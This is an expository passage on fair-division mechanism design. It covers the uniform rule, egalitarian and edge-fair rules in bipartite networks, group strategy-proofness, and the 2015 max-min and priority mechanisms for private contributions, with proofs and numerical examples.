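With a single supplier or a single demander, the network no longer matters and the problem becomes rationing. Economists usually study rationing with single-peaked preferences, where each agent has an ideal amount, its peak, and prefers more to less below the peak and less to more above it. For example, an employee who earns a fixed hourly wage may want some overtime but not too much.

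Yves Sprumont analysed this case in 1991. If $K$ units must be divided and agent $i$ has peak $p_i$, his uniform rule gives agent $i$

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \min(p_i, \lambda) & \text{if the peaks add up to at least } K, \\ \max(p_i, \mu) & \text{if they add up to at most } K, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ or $\mu$ is the number that makes the shares add up to $K$. If three employees want 4, 6 and 6 hours of overtime and there are 14 hours to assign, they get 4, 5 and 5. If there are 17 hours, they get 5, 6 and 6.

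Suppose there are 14 hours to divide, and the second employee, who gets 5 and wants 6, considers lying. Reporting any peak of 5 or more changes nothing. Reporting at least 4 but less than 5 yields the reported number, which is worse. Reporting less than 4 makes the peaks add up to less than 14, so the other two must work at least the 4 and 6 hours they want, which leaves the second employee with at most 4. Under honest reports the others get at most their peaks, so the second employee cannot gain by turning a shortage of hours into a surplus.

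As Chandramouli recounts, Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and leaves no agent preferring another's share. In this setting, the agents' preferences are private, but the amount to be divided is public.

### The egalitarian rule in a network

*Balancing supply and demand under bilateral constraints* (Bochet, İlkılıç and colleagues, 2012) extended the uniform rule to bipartite networks in which suppliers and demanders both have single-peaked preferences. The good can move only along links, and there are no payments. Chandramouli's list of applications includes assigning patients to hospitals and distributing emergency aid.

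In a network, some parts of the market can have too much supply while others have too little. In one of Chandramouli's examples, supplier 1 wants to send 10 units but can reach only demander 1, who wants 6. Supplier 2 wants to send 6 units and can reach demanders 1 and 2. Suppliers 3 and 4 want to send 4 and 8 units and can reach only demanders 2 and 3, who want 12 and 24 units.

If supplier 2 sends its 6 units to demander 1, supplier 1 has no customer left and only 18 units change hands. Trade is more efficient when supplier 1 serves demander 1 and the other suppliers send their 18 units to demanders 2 and 3. A minimum cut finds this division into two segments. The egalitarian rule then gives everyone on the short side of each segment their peak and divides the trade as equally as possible on the long side. Supplier 1 therefore sends 6 units, and demanders 2 and 3 receive 9 each.

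Chandramouli and Jay Sethuraman observe that the egalitarian rule is essentially Megiddo's algorithm. Its outcome is Lorenz dominant among the efficient allocations in which nobody trades more than their peak, meaning that for every number $k$, the $k$ smallest shares add up to at least as much as in any other such allocation. Bochet and colleagues also proved that no agent can gain by misreporting its peak or hiding a link. Only the egalitarian rule combines these properties with efficiency and a version of equal treatment for agents with equal preferences.

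Bochet, İlkılıç and Moulin (2013), in *Egalitarianism under earmark constraints*, study a model in which only one side has preferences. Examples include balancing workloads and rationing utilities after a storm. In the version with strategic suppliers, every demand must be met exactly, so some suppliers may have to send more than they want.

### Which groups can gain

Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2011), in *Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems*, proved that no group can gain by misreporting peaks in either model, including groups of both suppliers and demanders in the two-sided model. They count a group as gaining if at least one member gains and none loses. Since the rule is essentially Megiddo's algorithm, they conclude that his algorithm is also group strategy-proof in source and sink capacities when all other capacities are public.

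The definition Liu and colleagues adopted in 2015 is stricter, because it also forbids gains by agents outside the group. Megiddo's algorithm does not satisfy it. If D reports a capacity of 3 instead of 4, D sends 3 units and C sends 7. D loses one unit and C gains one, although C told the truth. In the terms of the previous section, the algorithm has own gains but not shared gains, because raising a supplier's capacity never reduces the amount that supplier sends but can reduce the amount another supplier sends.

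### A short proof for hidden capacity

Group strategy-proofness has a short proof when suppliers can only understate their capacities. Let $x$ be the list of shares under honest reports and $x'$ the list after a group of suppliers understates its capacities. Suppose no member of the group loses, so each member sends at least as much in $x'$ as in $x$.

Each member's false report must be at least its share in $x'$, and therefore at least its share in $x$. The other suppliers' reports have not changed, so $x$ is still feasible after the lie. $x$ was the leximin choice from all the outcomes feasible under honest reports, and the lie only removed some of the alternatives, so $x$ is still the leximin choice. Therefore $x' = x$ and nobody has gained.

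*Strategyproof and Consistent Rules for Bipartite Flow Problems* (Chandramouli and Sethuraman, 2013) reports that Karol Szwagrzak proved that the egalitarian rule has the property behind this argument. He calls it contraction invariance, which means that if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen allocation, the rule continues to choose it.

The proof relies on the leximin shares being unique, which divisibility guarantees. If two different lists of shares were both leximin, their average would also be feasible and would be more equal than either. With whole units, the average may not be feasible. If two suppliers compete to send a single unit, one must get nothing, and a poorly chosen rule for choosing between them could depend on their reports in a way that rewards lying.

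Chandramouli deals with this problem with lotteries. If two suppliers must share 5 whole units, each has an equal chance of sending 3 or 2, for an average of 2.5. The lottery version is again efficient and group strategy-proof in bipartite networks. Chandramouli also shows that no efficient mechanism is strategy-proof in general networks with indivisible goods.

### The proof for lies in both directions

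Agents can also overstate their peaks, which the short proof does not cover. In the one-sided model, a lie can also shift the boundary between the two segments. Chandramouli and Sethuraman use cuts to show that a lie that shifts the boundary cannot succeed.

Suppliers send at most their peaks in the rationed segment and at least their peaks in the overloaded segment. A minimum cut separates the two segments, so rationed suppliers have no links to demanders in the overloaded segment, and overloaded suppliers send nothing to demanders in the rationed segment, even where links exist.

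Suppose a group lies, none of its members loses, and some demanders move from the rationed to the overloaded segment. Call these demanders $D'$, and let $T$ be the suppliers that were rationed under honest reports and have links to $D'$. Under honest reports, $D'$ receives everything from $T$. After the lie, every supplier in $T$ is in the overloaded segment and can send only to $D'$. Therefore

$$\sum_{k \in T} x'_k \ \le\ \sum_{j \in D'} d_j \ \le\ \sum_{k \in T} x_k .$$

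So the suppliers in $T$ send no more in total after the lie than before. Each of them sent at most its peak before the lie. Those outside the lying group now send at least their peaks, and those inside it would be worse off sending less, so no supplier in $T$ sends less. Since the total has not risen, each sends exactly as much as before.

Since $T$ and $D'$ trade only with each other in both cases, removing them does not affect anyone else. The removal leaves a smaller network in which a group could gain, which is a contradiction because Chandramouli and Sethuraman start with the smallest such network. A mirror-image argument rules out moves in the other direction. The comparison is the same as in the overtime example, but with a group of suppliers on one side of a cut instead of a single employee.

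The lie therefore doesn't change the segments, though it could change the shares within them. A rationed member that reported a peak below its honest share would get at most that peak and be worse off. So the honest allocation $x$ is still feasible after the lie, and Chandramouli and Sethuraman conclude that the rule still selects it.

This last step needs care, because a member that already gets its peak can change the allocation by reporting a higher peak. Suppose the rule selected a different allocation $x'$. The egalitarian allocation has the smallest sum of squared shares in its segment, so this sum is smaller for $x'$ than for $x$. Because the sum of squares is convex, moving a small fraction of the way from $x$ to $x'$ also lowers it.

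The mixture also respects the honest peaks if the fraction is small enough. Suppliers below their peaks have room for a small increase. Group members at their peaks have the same share in $x$ and $x'$, since any change would hurt them. Honest suppliers outside the group never exceed their peaks in this segment. The mixture is therefore available under honest reports and more equal than $x$, which contradicts the choice of $x$. The argument for the overloaded segment is the same with the inequalities reversed. Like the short proof, this step requires divisible goods, because the mixture might move only a tiny part of a unit.

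Chandramouli studies rules that choose efficient allocations and never exceed anyone's peak, and shows that groups cannot manipulate such a rule exactly when it satisfies strong invariance. This property requires that if an agent gets less than its peak and changes its report to any other amount that is at least its current share, nobody's share changes.

A group can profit from a lie that leaves the liar's own share unchanged. In one of Chandramouli's examples, a rule switches between two methods of division when one demander's report falls below 5. The demander's true peak is 6, but it gets the same amount if it reports 4, so it has no reason to lie on its own. The lie gives a supplier an extra unit, however, so the two can profit as a group.

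### Hidden links

The results on peaks do not carry over fully to links. In the one-sided model, even a single agent can gain by hiding a link. Chandramouli and Sethuraman describe a supplier that wants to send 1 unit and has links to two demanders, each of whom needs 1. The supplier has to send 2 units if it reveals both links, but only 1, its peak, if it hides one of them.

In the two-sided model, no agent has to trade more than its peak, and hiding a link never helps an agent acting alone. But a supplier and a demander can still collude. Suppose suppliers 1 and 2 want to send 1 unit each, and demanders 1 and 2 want 2 units each. Supplier 1 can reach both demanders, but supplier 2 can reach only demander 2. The egalitarian rule gives each demander 1 unit. If supplier 1 hides its link to demander 1, demander 2 gets both units. Supplier 1 still sends its peak of 1 unit, so it is no worse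 off.

Requiring every member of the group to gain would not exclude all such cases. In 2004, Bogomolnaia and Moulin constructed an example, with four agents on each side, in which all members of a mixed group of suppliers and demanders gain. Chandramouli and Sethuraman proved that groups consisting only of suppliers or only of demanders cannot profit from hiding links.

New links can also hurt agents who are not part of them. Suppose two suppliers want to send 5 units each. Supplier 1 can reach only a demander who wants 3, and supplier 2 can reach only a demander who wants 1, so they send 3 and 1. If supplier 2 gains a link to the first demander, the suppliers send 2 each, which leaves supplier 1 worse off even though more flows are feasible.

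### Consistency and the edge-fair rule

A rule is consistent if the remaining agents' shares stay the same when some agents leave with their shares and the rule is applied again. For networks, Chandramouli and Sethuraman apply this to links. If one link is removed along with its flow, and the supply and demand at its two ends are reduced by that amount, applying the rule again should give every other link the same flow as before.

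The egalitarian rule fails this test in the network with the new link. Supplier 1 sends 2 units to the first demander, while supplier 2 sends 1 unit to each demander. If supplier 2's link to the second demander is removed, together with the unit it carries, the rule has each supplier send 1.5 units to the first demander instead of 2 and 1. The split changes because the unit supplier 2 sent to the second demander no longer counts toward its total.

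The edge-fair rule, which Chandramouli and Sethuraman introduced in 2013, chooses among the maximum flows by applying leximin to links instead of agents. It solves a series of linear programs, each of which maximises the smallest flow $t$ on any active link. After each program, it fixes the links that cannot carry more.

In the same network, the first program gives $t = 1$ and fixes the flow on supplier 2's link to the second demander at 1 unit. The second program gives $t = 1.5$ for the other two links, so supplier 1 sends 1.5 units and supplier 2 sends 2.5. Removing a link along with its flow no longer changes the flows on the other links.

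The edge-fair rule is consistent, but it divides the flow less equally between the suppliers. Supplier 1 could send half a unit more to the first demander, and supplier 2 half a unit less, without affecting anyone else. Chandramouli and Sethuraman proved that no consistent rule can always give Lorenz dominant allocations or prevent this kind of envy. The edge-fair rule is still efficient and group strategy-proof with respect to peaks, because it satisfies strong invariance. A designer can therefore choose between equality and consistency without giving up truthful reports of peaks.

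### Whose traffic the capacity carries

In Megiddo's problem, a supplier's private capacity limits only the flow of its own goods. If C reports 6 units instead of 12, all four suppliers can still send their original shares, including C's share of 6. C can make the truthful outcome infeasible only by reporting less than it would send under truthful reporting, which reduces its own share. The short proof depends on this link between an agent's report and its own flow. It works for any network, bipartite or not, as long as the private capacities belong to the sources and each limits only its owner's flow.

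When a user relays files, its capacity also carries other people's traffic. By understating that capacity, the user can make the outcome of honest reporting infeasible, even if the reported capacity is enough for its own download. The centre then has to choose a different outcome, and the short proof does not rule out that the user prefers it.

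## The max-min mechanism of 2015: growing feasible sets and utilities that can be lowered

In their 2015 paper, Liu and colleagues remove the relaying user's motive for hiding capacity by giving every agent the same utility. All agents then want this shared utility to be as high as possible, and hiding resources cannot raise it if larger reports only add feasible outcomes. The centre must also be able to equalise utilities without reducing the lowest one, which requires a further condition on the environment.

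### The environment

An environment consists of $n$ agents, a set of possible contributions for each agent, public information, a set of outcomes, and the agents' utility functions. The public information, which can include shared resources, never changes, so the formulas here omit it. As before, $F(s)$ is the feasible set for a list of reports $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$.

A partial order $\le_i$ ranks agent $i$'s possible contributions from smaller to larger, though it need not rank every pair. If contributions consist of processors and memory, the natural order places (2, 1) below (3, 1) but does not rank (3, 1) against (1, 3). The order also determines which lies the model allows. An agent with 3 processors and 1 unit of memory can report (2, 1) but not (1, 3).

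The environment is resource-monotone if, for every agent $i$ and all reports by the others,

$$F(s_i', s_{-i}) \subseteq F(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{whenever } s_i' \le_i s_i .$$

The definition is stated for a change in one report, but it also applies when several agents reduce their reports, because the reports can be reduced one at a time and none of these reductions can add feasible outcomes. The condition always holds if the centre may leave contributed resources unused, because it can then treat any report as a smaller one.

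Liu and colleagues also assume that there is an empty outcome, which no agent prefers to any other outcome. In a computing pool, this is the outcome in which nobody receives anything.

### Lowering one agent's utility at a time

Let $w(o)$ be the lowest utility that any agent has in outcome $o$. A max-min optimum is a feasible outcome with the highest possible $w(o)$. The environment is continuous if, for every list of reports, every max-min optimum $o$, every agent $i$ and every level $v \le u_i(o)$, there is a feasible outcome $o'$ with

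$$u_i(o') = v \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(o') = u_j(o) \ \text{ for all } j \ne i .$$

Continuity here means that, for a fixed list of reports, the centre can throw away any part of one agent's utility without affecting anyone else. The name fits only in the sense that the agent's utility can take every lower level. In mathematics, continuity usually means that small changes in a function's input cause only small changes in its output, but this condition compares outcomes under the same reports.

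Taken literally, the definition requires arbitrarily low utilities, which is impossible if utility is the number of jobs an agent completes. The mechanism only has to lower agents to the lowest utility in $o$, but even that can fail if the agents' utility scales differ. If agent 1's utility can never exceed 1, and agent 2's utility is 5 even when it receives nothing, the centre cannot lower agent 2 to 1. It can lower agent 2 to 5 instead, and the proof of truthfulness still works.

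Bargaining theory has a similar assumption, called free disposal. Salamanca Lugo explains in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions* that if agents always prefer more and can throw goods away freely, the set of reachable utility combinations is comprehensive. This means that if the agents can reach a combination $u$, they can also reach every combination that gives nobody more than $u$ does. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, use a version in which nobody falls below the utility they have if bargaining fails.

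Comprehensiveness allows the centre to lower several agents' utilities together from any feasible outcome, while continuity requires only that it can lower one agent's utility at a time from a max-min optimum. Suppose two agents can reach the utilities (1, 1) and any combination that lowers just one of them. The only max-min optimum is (1, 1), so the environment is continuous, but the set is not comprehensive because (0.5, 0.5) is not feasible.

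Salamanca Lugo also warns that when agents have private information, being able to throw goods away no longer guarantees a comprehensive set of utilities, because the agents must have a reason to tell the truth. Continuity avoids this complication because it concerns only what is feasible once the reports are fixed. Truthfulness needs a separate proof.

### The mechanism and its proof

The mechanism has three steps:

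1. Run any max-min algorithm on the reports to obtain an outcome $o_0$, and let $u^*$ be the lowest utility in it.
2. For $i = 1, 2, \dots, n$, find a feasible outcome $o_i$ in which agent $i$ has utility $u^*$ and every other agent has the same utility as in $o_{i-1}$.
3. Return $o_n$.

In the example with 12 units, agent 2 could gain by hiding units because the algorithm happened to return the division 2, 2, 8 for the honest reports and 2, 5, 2 for the false ones. The mechanism turns both into 2, 2, 2. It works with any max-min algorithm, however the algorithm breaks ties.

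Continuity lets the centre lower agent 1's utility because $o_0$ is a max-min optimum. To lower agent 2's utility next, the centre needs $o_1$ to be a max-min optimum too. In $o_1$, agent 1 has exactly $u^*$ and everyone else has at least $u^*$, so the lowest utility is still $u^*$, the highest possible for these reports. The same argument applies to $o_2$ and every later outcome, so all agents end with utility $u^*$.

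In a continuous environment, the centre can repeat the step because the definition covers every max-min optimum, including those the algorithm did not return. Suppose three agents can reach (1, 2, 2) and every combination that lowers exactly one of these utilities. The centre can lower agent 2's utility to reach (1, 1, 2), which is also a max-min optimum. It cannot then lower agent 3's utility, because (1, 1, 1) is not feasible. This environment is therefore not continuous, even though the centre could lower any single agent's utility from (1, 2, 2).

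To prove truthfulness, suppose that agent $i$ has $s_i$ and considers reporting a smaller amount $s_i'$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
u_i\big(M(s_i, s_{-i})\big) &= \max_{o \in F(s_i, s_{-i})} w(o) \\
&\ge \max_{o \in F(s_i', s_{-i})} w(o) \\
&= u_i\big(M(s_i', s_{-i})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the mechanism gives every agent a utility equal to the highest achievable minimum. The second line follows from resource monotonicity, since the feasible set under the honest report contains the one under the false report, so the maximum over it is at least as high. The third line applies the reasoning of the first to the false report. Hidden resources are worth nothing to the agent, so it cannot gain by hiding them.

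The proof needs only one consequence of resource monotonicity: the highest achievable minimum utility never falls when a report rises. A larger report could remove some feasible outcomes without creating a reason to hide resources, as long as an equally good max-min optimum remains.

Liu and colleagues bound the mechanism's running time by the time for one run of the algorithm plus $n$ searches for an outcome with one utility lowered. When these searches are quick, as they often are, a truthful max-min mechanism takes little more computation than a max-min algorithm.

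With this kind of truthfulness, honesty never hurts an agent but may not help it. In the example with 12 units, the pool needs only 6 units to give everyone 2, and any two agents contribute at least 7. An agent that hides everything therefore still receives 2. If contributing made an agent even slightly worse off, each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. But if agents 2 and 3 both hid everything, the pool would hold only 3 units and everyone would receive 1.

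### Lies by groups

If several agents under-report, the feasible set again shrinks or stays the same, so the common utility cannot rise and no agent gains, whether inside or outside the group. The mechanism is therefore group strategy-proof in the demanding sense that Liu and colleagues use. It also has shared gains, meaning nobody loses when contributions grow.

Hirata and Kasuya (2026), in *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism*, mention two standard definitions of group strategy-proofness and choose the weaker one, under which a group lie succeeds only if every agent that misreports gains. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) defends this choice because each member then clearly has a reason to take part. Under the stronger definition, which appears in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between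 two alternatives* (2022), a group lie succeeds if at least one member gains and none loses.

The table shows which lies each definition rules out when agents A and B lie together and agent C is honest.

| Change in utility for A, B and C | Weaker standard definition | Stronger standard definition | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, 0 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| +1, 0, 0 | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
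| +2, −1, 0 | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| 0, 0, +1 | allowed | allowed | ruled out |

The third row matters if agents can do each other favours outside the mechanism, because A could then compensate B and still be better off. In the last row, the liars gain nothing themselves, so ruling this case out protects against agents that want to help C.

The demanding definition is easy to satisfy when utilities are equal. Agents who compete for the same places have opposing interests, which makes even the stronger standard definition hard to meet. Hirata and Kasuya note that deferred acceptance, a common method for assigning students to schools, meets it only in highly special cases.

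### When one of the conditions fails

Suppose agent 2 can hide a resource. If it does, the only feasible outcome gives agents 1 and 2 the utilities (0, 2). If it reports the resource, (1, 1) also becomes feasible. The environment is resource-monotone, because reporting more removes no feasible outcomes. But every max-min rule chooses (1, 1) when both are feasible and (0, 2) when agent 2 hides the resource, so agent 2 gains by hiding it. The environment is not continuous, because the centre cannot lower agent 2's utility in (0, 2).

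A max-min rule may reward agents for hiding resources if the centre can lower utilities but does not. Suppose two agents share a processor that is available for 2 hours, and each agent's utility is the number of hours it can use. Each hour of agent 1's work also requires one unit of graphics memory. Agent 2 has the only unit and does not need it. If agent 2 reports $g$ units, agent 1 can use at most $g$ hours, so the largest achievable minimum utility is $g$.

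| Graphics memory reported | Hours if no time goes unused | Hours after lowering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If the centre gives agent 2 all the time that agent 1 cannot use, agent 2 receives $2 - g$ hours and does best by reporting no memory. If the centre then lowers agent 2's utility, agent 2 receives $g$ hours and does best by reporting all its memory.

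Resource monotonicity can fail when a larger pool comes with obligations. Suppose two agents have 6 units each, and a regulation requires any pool with more than 10 reported units to hold half of them in reserve. If both agents report honestly, the pool has 12 units and can distribute 6, so each agent gets 3. If agent 1 reports 4, the pool has 10 units and each agent gets 5. The centre can always discard part of an agent's share, so the environment is continuous. But the larger report makes the division (5, 5) infeasible, so agent 1 gains by hiding 2 units under every max-min rule.

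Max-min rules can be truthful without continuity. Salamanca Lugo uses two agents whose reachable utilities lie on a straight line to show that an efficient outcome with equal gains may not exist without free disposal. If, for example, agent 2 always has twice the utility of agent 1, the centre cannot lower either agent's utility alone, so the environment is not continuous. But the agents always gain or lose together, so a max-min rule that never lowers utilities is truthful if larger reports only add feasible outcomes.

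### Agents with outside options

Lowering every agent to the same utility could leave one with less than its outside option $r_i$, which depends only on public information. Liu and colleagues observe that the mechanism works just as well if it first applies a strictly increasing function $f_i$ to each agent's utility, then maximises the lowest $f_i(u_i)$ and lowers every agent to that value.

The mechanism maximises the smallest gain over the outside options $r_i$ when $f_i(u_i) = u_i - r_i$, as Kalai's egalitarian solution does. It maximises the smallest ratio of utility to outside option when $f_i(u_i) = u_i / r_i$. The ratio version requires positive outside options, so it does not work if each agent's utility is minus its download time. Both versions are individually rational if some feasible outcome gives every agent at least its outside option.

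A further version keeps the lowest utility as its objective but considers only individually rational outcomes. Liu and colleagues state without proof that this can also be truthful, and their network mechanism shows how to do the lowering. Let $V_r(s)$ be the highest possible lowest utility among the feasible outcomes that give every agent at least its outside option. The mechanism then lowers each agent to

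$$u_i = \max\big(V_r(s),\ r_i\big).$$

The outside options do not depend on the reports, so larger reports only add individually rational outcomes. $V_r(s)$ therefore never falls when a report rises, and neither does any agent's utility.

Suppose three agents can each use any number of units, and their outside options are 1, 2 and 6. The table shows how each version divides a pool of 12 units, and the pool of 10 left when an agent hides 2.

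| Objective | Division of 12 units | Division of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain | 2, 3, 7 | 1.33, 2.33, 6.33 |
| Smallest ratio | 1.33, 2.67, 8 | 1.11, 2.22, 6.67 |
| Lowest utility, subject to outside options | 3, 3, 6 | 2, 2, 6 |

Maximising the smallest ratio favours agent 3, who has the best outside option. Maximising the lowest utility is best for agent 1 in both pools, but agent 3 then gains nothing by taking part.

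The original definition of continuity concerns only outcomes that maximise the lowest utility among all feasible outcomes. Each version needs the same ability to lower utilities at the optima of its own objective. Full free disposal guarantees this, as long as the centre never has to lower an agent's utility below that of receiving nothing.

### The cost of wasted resources

Liu and colleagues concede that their mechanism is wasteful and ask whether another truthful max-min mechanism could achieve a higher total utility. In the example with 12 units, the mechanism leaves half the pool unused. If agent 1 could use only 0.1 units instead of 2, everyone would receive 0.1, and 11.7 units would go unused. The mechanism can therefore waste a share of the pool arbitrarily close to 100%.

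Discarding resources is a known substitute for payments. In *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) use it to make agents truthful about their tastes. Their mechanism guarantees each agent at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the value the agent would get under proportional fairness, and they prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half of that value. The max-min mechanism for private contributions has no comparable guarantee.

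The centre need not destroy the unused resources, since it could give them to people outside the group, but it must not return them to the agents afterwards. If agent 2 hides its graphics memory and the processor stands idle, giving agent 2 the unused hours would hurt nobody. But if agent 2 expects this, it again has a reason to hide the memory. The centre therefore has to commit to withholding those hours from agent 2.

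In some environments, lowering wastes nothing. Dominant resource fairness gives all agents the same dominant share, and Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, point out that it is Pareto efficient when every agent needs some of every resource. In one of their examples, two resources are available in amounts of 1, and three agents need them in these proportions:

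| Agent | Resource 1 | Resource 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each agent receives a dominant share of 5/11, which exhausts resource 1. Although 3/11 of resource 2 is left over, nobody can use it without more of resource 1.

Now suppose agent 3 needs no resource 1. Resource 1 runs out when the common share reaches 0.5, leaving a fifth of resource 2 unused. Agent 3 could use this to raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7, so stopping at equal shares is wasteful. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes this problem and a remedy that works in rounds. Whenever a resource runs out, the algorithm sets aside the agents that need it and continues to raise the others' shares.

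With private contributions, continuing in this way can again reward agents for hiding resources. In the graphics memory example, agent 1 stops when the memory runs out, and agent 2 then receives all the remaining hours. The less memory agent 2 reports, the sooner agent 1 stops and the more hours agent 2 gets.

As the earlier computing example showed, equalizing dominant shares can reward agents for hiding resources, even when the allocation wastes nothing. An agent's dominant share is a fraction of the total reported resources, so the same number of jobs can be a different share when agents report more. The theorem of Liu and colleagues requires a measure of utility that does not depend on the reports, such as the number of completed jobs.

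Some waste is unavoidable in the graphics memory example. When agent 2 reports its full unit, a max-min rule must give each agent one hour. A truthful rule therefore cannot give agent 2 more than one hour when it reports less, even though $2 - g$ hours are available for it. But a rule can waste less than the 2015 mechanism. For example, always giving agent 2 one hour and agent 1 $g$ hours is truthful and max-min optimal. If agent 2 reports no memory, this rule leaves one hour unused, while the 2015 mechanism leaves two.

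Conley and Wilkie show why such improvements depend on the environment. They consider all bounded comprehensive sets of utilities, including non-convex ones. They prove that equal gains are the only solution that treats agents symmetrically, is weakly efficient, does not depend on where each utility scale has its zero, and never hurts anyone when the set grows.

To see why, set the disagreement utilities to zero and let $a$ be the highest utility that all agents can have at once. Compare the actual set with two symmetric ones:

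- **A smaller set**, in which nobody has more than $a$. Symmetry and weak efficiency require the solution to give everyone $a$. The actual set contains this one, so everyone must have at least $a$ there.
- **A larger set**, in which at least one agent has no more than $a$ and a common upper limit applies to all. The solution must again give everyone $a$. This set contains the actual one, so nobody can have more than $a$ there.

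Any less wasteful solution must therefore violate one of the four properties somewhere among these sets. A particular environment may produce only some of these sets, so better rules may be possible there. For example, Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2022) prove that a leximin rule for agents that pool resources over several rounds is both non-wasteful and group strategy-proof.

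## The priority mechanism of 2015: why small losses and jumps matter

The second mechanism that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2015 wastes nothing, whereas the max-min mechanism can leave most of a pool unused. It returns the serial optimum, which serves the agents one after another in a fixed order, and still gives each agent at least its outside option.

The pool again holds 12 units, with outside options of 1 and the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 can use only 2 units, so the division is 2, 9, 1. If any one agent hides 3 units, the pool shrinks to 9 and the division becomes 2, 6, 1. Agent 2 therefore loses by hiding units, while agents 1 and 3 get the same as before.

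In a resource-monotone environment, the first agent in the order cannot gain by hiding resources, because the mechanism picks that agent's favourite outcome and reporting less only removes options. An agent further down gets what the agents ahead of it leave. If it hides resources that those agents need, their loss may leave more for it. Liu and colleagues rule out this kind of gain with two further conditions.

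### The conditions and the theorem

Contributions are now single numbers, and for every list of reports there is a feasible outcome that gives all agents at least their outside options. Let $o$ be the serial optimum for the reports $s$. The utility functions are monotone if, for all reports, every agent $i$ and every loss $\delta$ with $0 < \delta \le u_i(o) - r_i$, every sufficiently small cut $\varepsilon > 0$ leaves an outcome $o' \in F(s_i - \varepsilon, s_{-i})$ with

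$$u_i(o') \ge u_i(o) - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(o') = u_j(o) \ \text{ for all } j \ne i .$$

An agent that gets more than its outside option can therefore absorb a small cut in its contribution by itself and lose only a little. Liu and colleagues do not specify which outcomes $o$ the definition covers, but the proof requires it only for the serial optimum.

This condition compares the outcomes that are feasible under two nearby reports. Its name is misleading because economists usually call a utility function monotone if more goods never make the agent worse off. The condition also differs from the continuity of an environment, which lets the centre lower one agent's utility while all reports stay the same.

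The pool of 12 units meets the condition because, if agent 1 withholds a tenth of a unit, agent 1 could take 1.9 units instead of 2 while agents 2 and 3 still get 9 and 1. The condition requires only that this outcome be feasible. The mechanism chooses a different one, since it serves agent 1 first and lets agent 2 bear the loss.

The other condition is that each agent's utility under the mechanism is continuous in its own report, meaning that it does not jump as the report changes. The theorem states that if this condition holds, the environment is resource-monotone, and the utility functions are monotone, then a serially optimal algorithm is itself a truthful and individually rational mechanism. The centre does not have to adjust the algorithm's output, unlike in the max-min mechanism.

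Liu and colleagues state this theorem without proof in the short published version of their paper. The full version has a brief proof, which is easier to follow when split into two stages, first for small cuts and then for large ones.

### Why a small cut cannot help

Fix the other agents' reports and let $x(t)$ be agent $i$'s utility when it reports $t$. Suppose $x(t) > r_i$, and let $o$ be the serial optimum at report $t$. Agent $i$ lowers its report slightly to $t'$, and the mechanism returns $o'$. Assume, for contradiction, that agent $i$ is better off in $o'$.

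Because the environment is resource-monotone, $o'$ was already feasible at $t$, where the mechanism chose $o$ instead. The first agent in the order whose utility differs between the two outcomes, agent $k$, must be worse off in $o'$, or the mechanism would have chosen $o'$ at $t$. Since agent $i$ is better off in $o'$, agent $k$ must come before $i$.

Because utility functions are monotone, there is a third outcome, $o''$, that is feasible at $t'$ and gives everyone except $i$ the same utility as $o$. The agents ahead of $k$ are equally well off in $o''$ and $o'$, but $k$ is better off in $o''$. The mechanism should therefore have chosen $o''$ over $o'$ at $t'$, which is a contradiction.

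This argument works however much agent $i$ loses in $o''$, as long as it keeps its outside option. The bound on the loss limits how far $i$'s utility can fall. After a small cut, the agents ahead of $i$ keep exactly the utilities they had, so the mechanism gives $i$ at least what it gets in $o''$, and its utility drops by at most $\delta$. As long as agent $i$ has more than its outside option, a small enough cut can neither raise its utility nor cause a sudden drop.

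### From small cuts to large ones

Large lies are harder to analyse directly. In their 2014 paper on networks, Liu and colleagues note that if a user reports far less bandwidth than it has, the flows can differ completely from those under the honest report. The paper therefore relies on local properties of the serial optimum.

A series of small cuts may not add up to a large one, because how small each cut must be depends on the current report. The permitted cuts might shrink from half a unit to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, in which case even infinitely many of them would never lower the report by more than one unit.

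A technique called real induction solves this problem. Ordinary induction moves from each whole number to the next, whereas real induction moves along an interval and needs an extra step to get past points that the smaller steps approach but never reach. Clark (2012), in *The Instructor's Guide to Real Induction*, traces the idea back to at least 1919 and observes that many mathematicians still think of induction as a method for whole numbers only.

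To apply it here, choose a ceiling $c$ that is at least the honest utility $x(s_i)$ and strictly above the outside option $r_i$. The claim is that agent $i$'s utility never exceeds $c$ as its report falls.

1. At the honest report, the utility is at most $c$ by the choice of $c$.
2. If the utility is at most $c$ at some report $t$, the same is true for all slightly lower reports. When $x(t) > r_i$, this follows from the argument about small cuts. When $x(t) = r_i$, that argument does not apply, but the utility is strictly below $c$ and continuity prevents it from jumping above $c$.
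3. If the utility is at most $c$ at every report from $s_i$ down to $t$, not counting $t$ itself, continuity implies that it is also at most $c$ at $t$.

Suppose the utility exceeded $c$ somewhere. Moving down from the honest report, we would reach a boundary where every report above it is safe but some reports arbitrarily close below it are not. By the third step, the boundary itself is safe. By the second, all reports slightly below it are also safe, which is a contradiction.

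If the honest utility is above the outside option, setting $c = x(s_i)$ shows that no lower report gives the agent more. If the two are equal, the claim holds for every $c$ above $r_i$, so no lower report gives the agent more than $r_i$. The mechanism is therefore truthful.

Liu and colleagues complete the proof differently. They look for the first peak in the agent's utility as its report falls from a point where the agent gets only its outside option. They argue that a small cut in the report from just before the peak would raise the agent's utility, contradicting the first part of the proof. But the permitted cuts may be too small to reach the peak from there. Real induction closes this gap without further assumptions.

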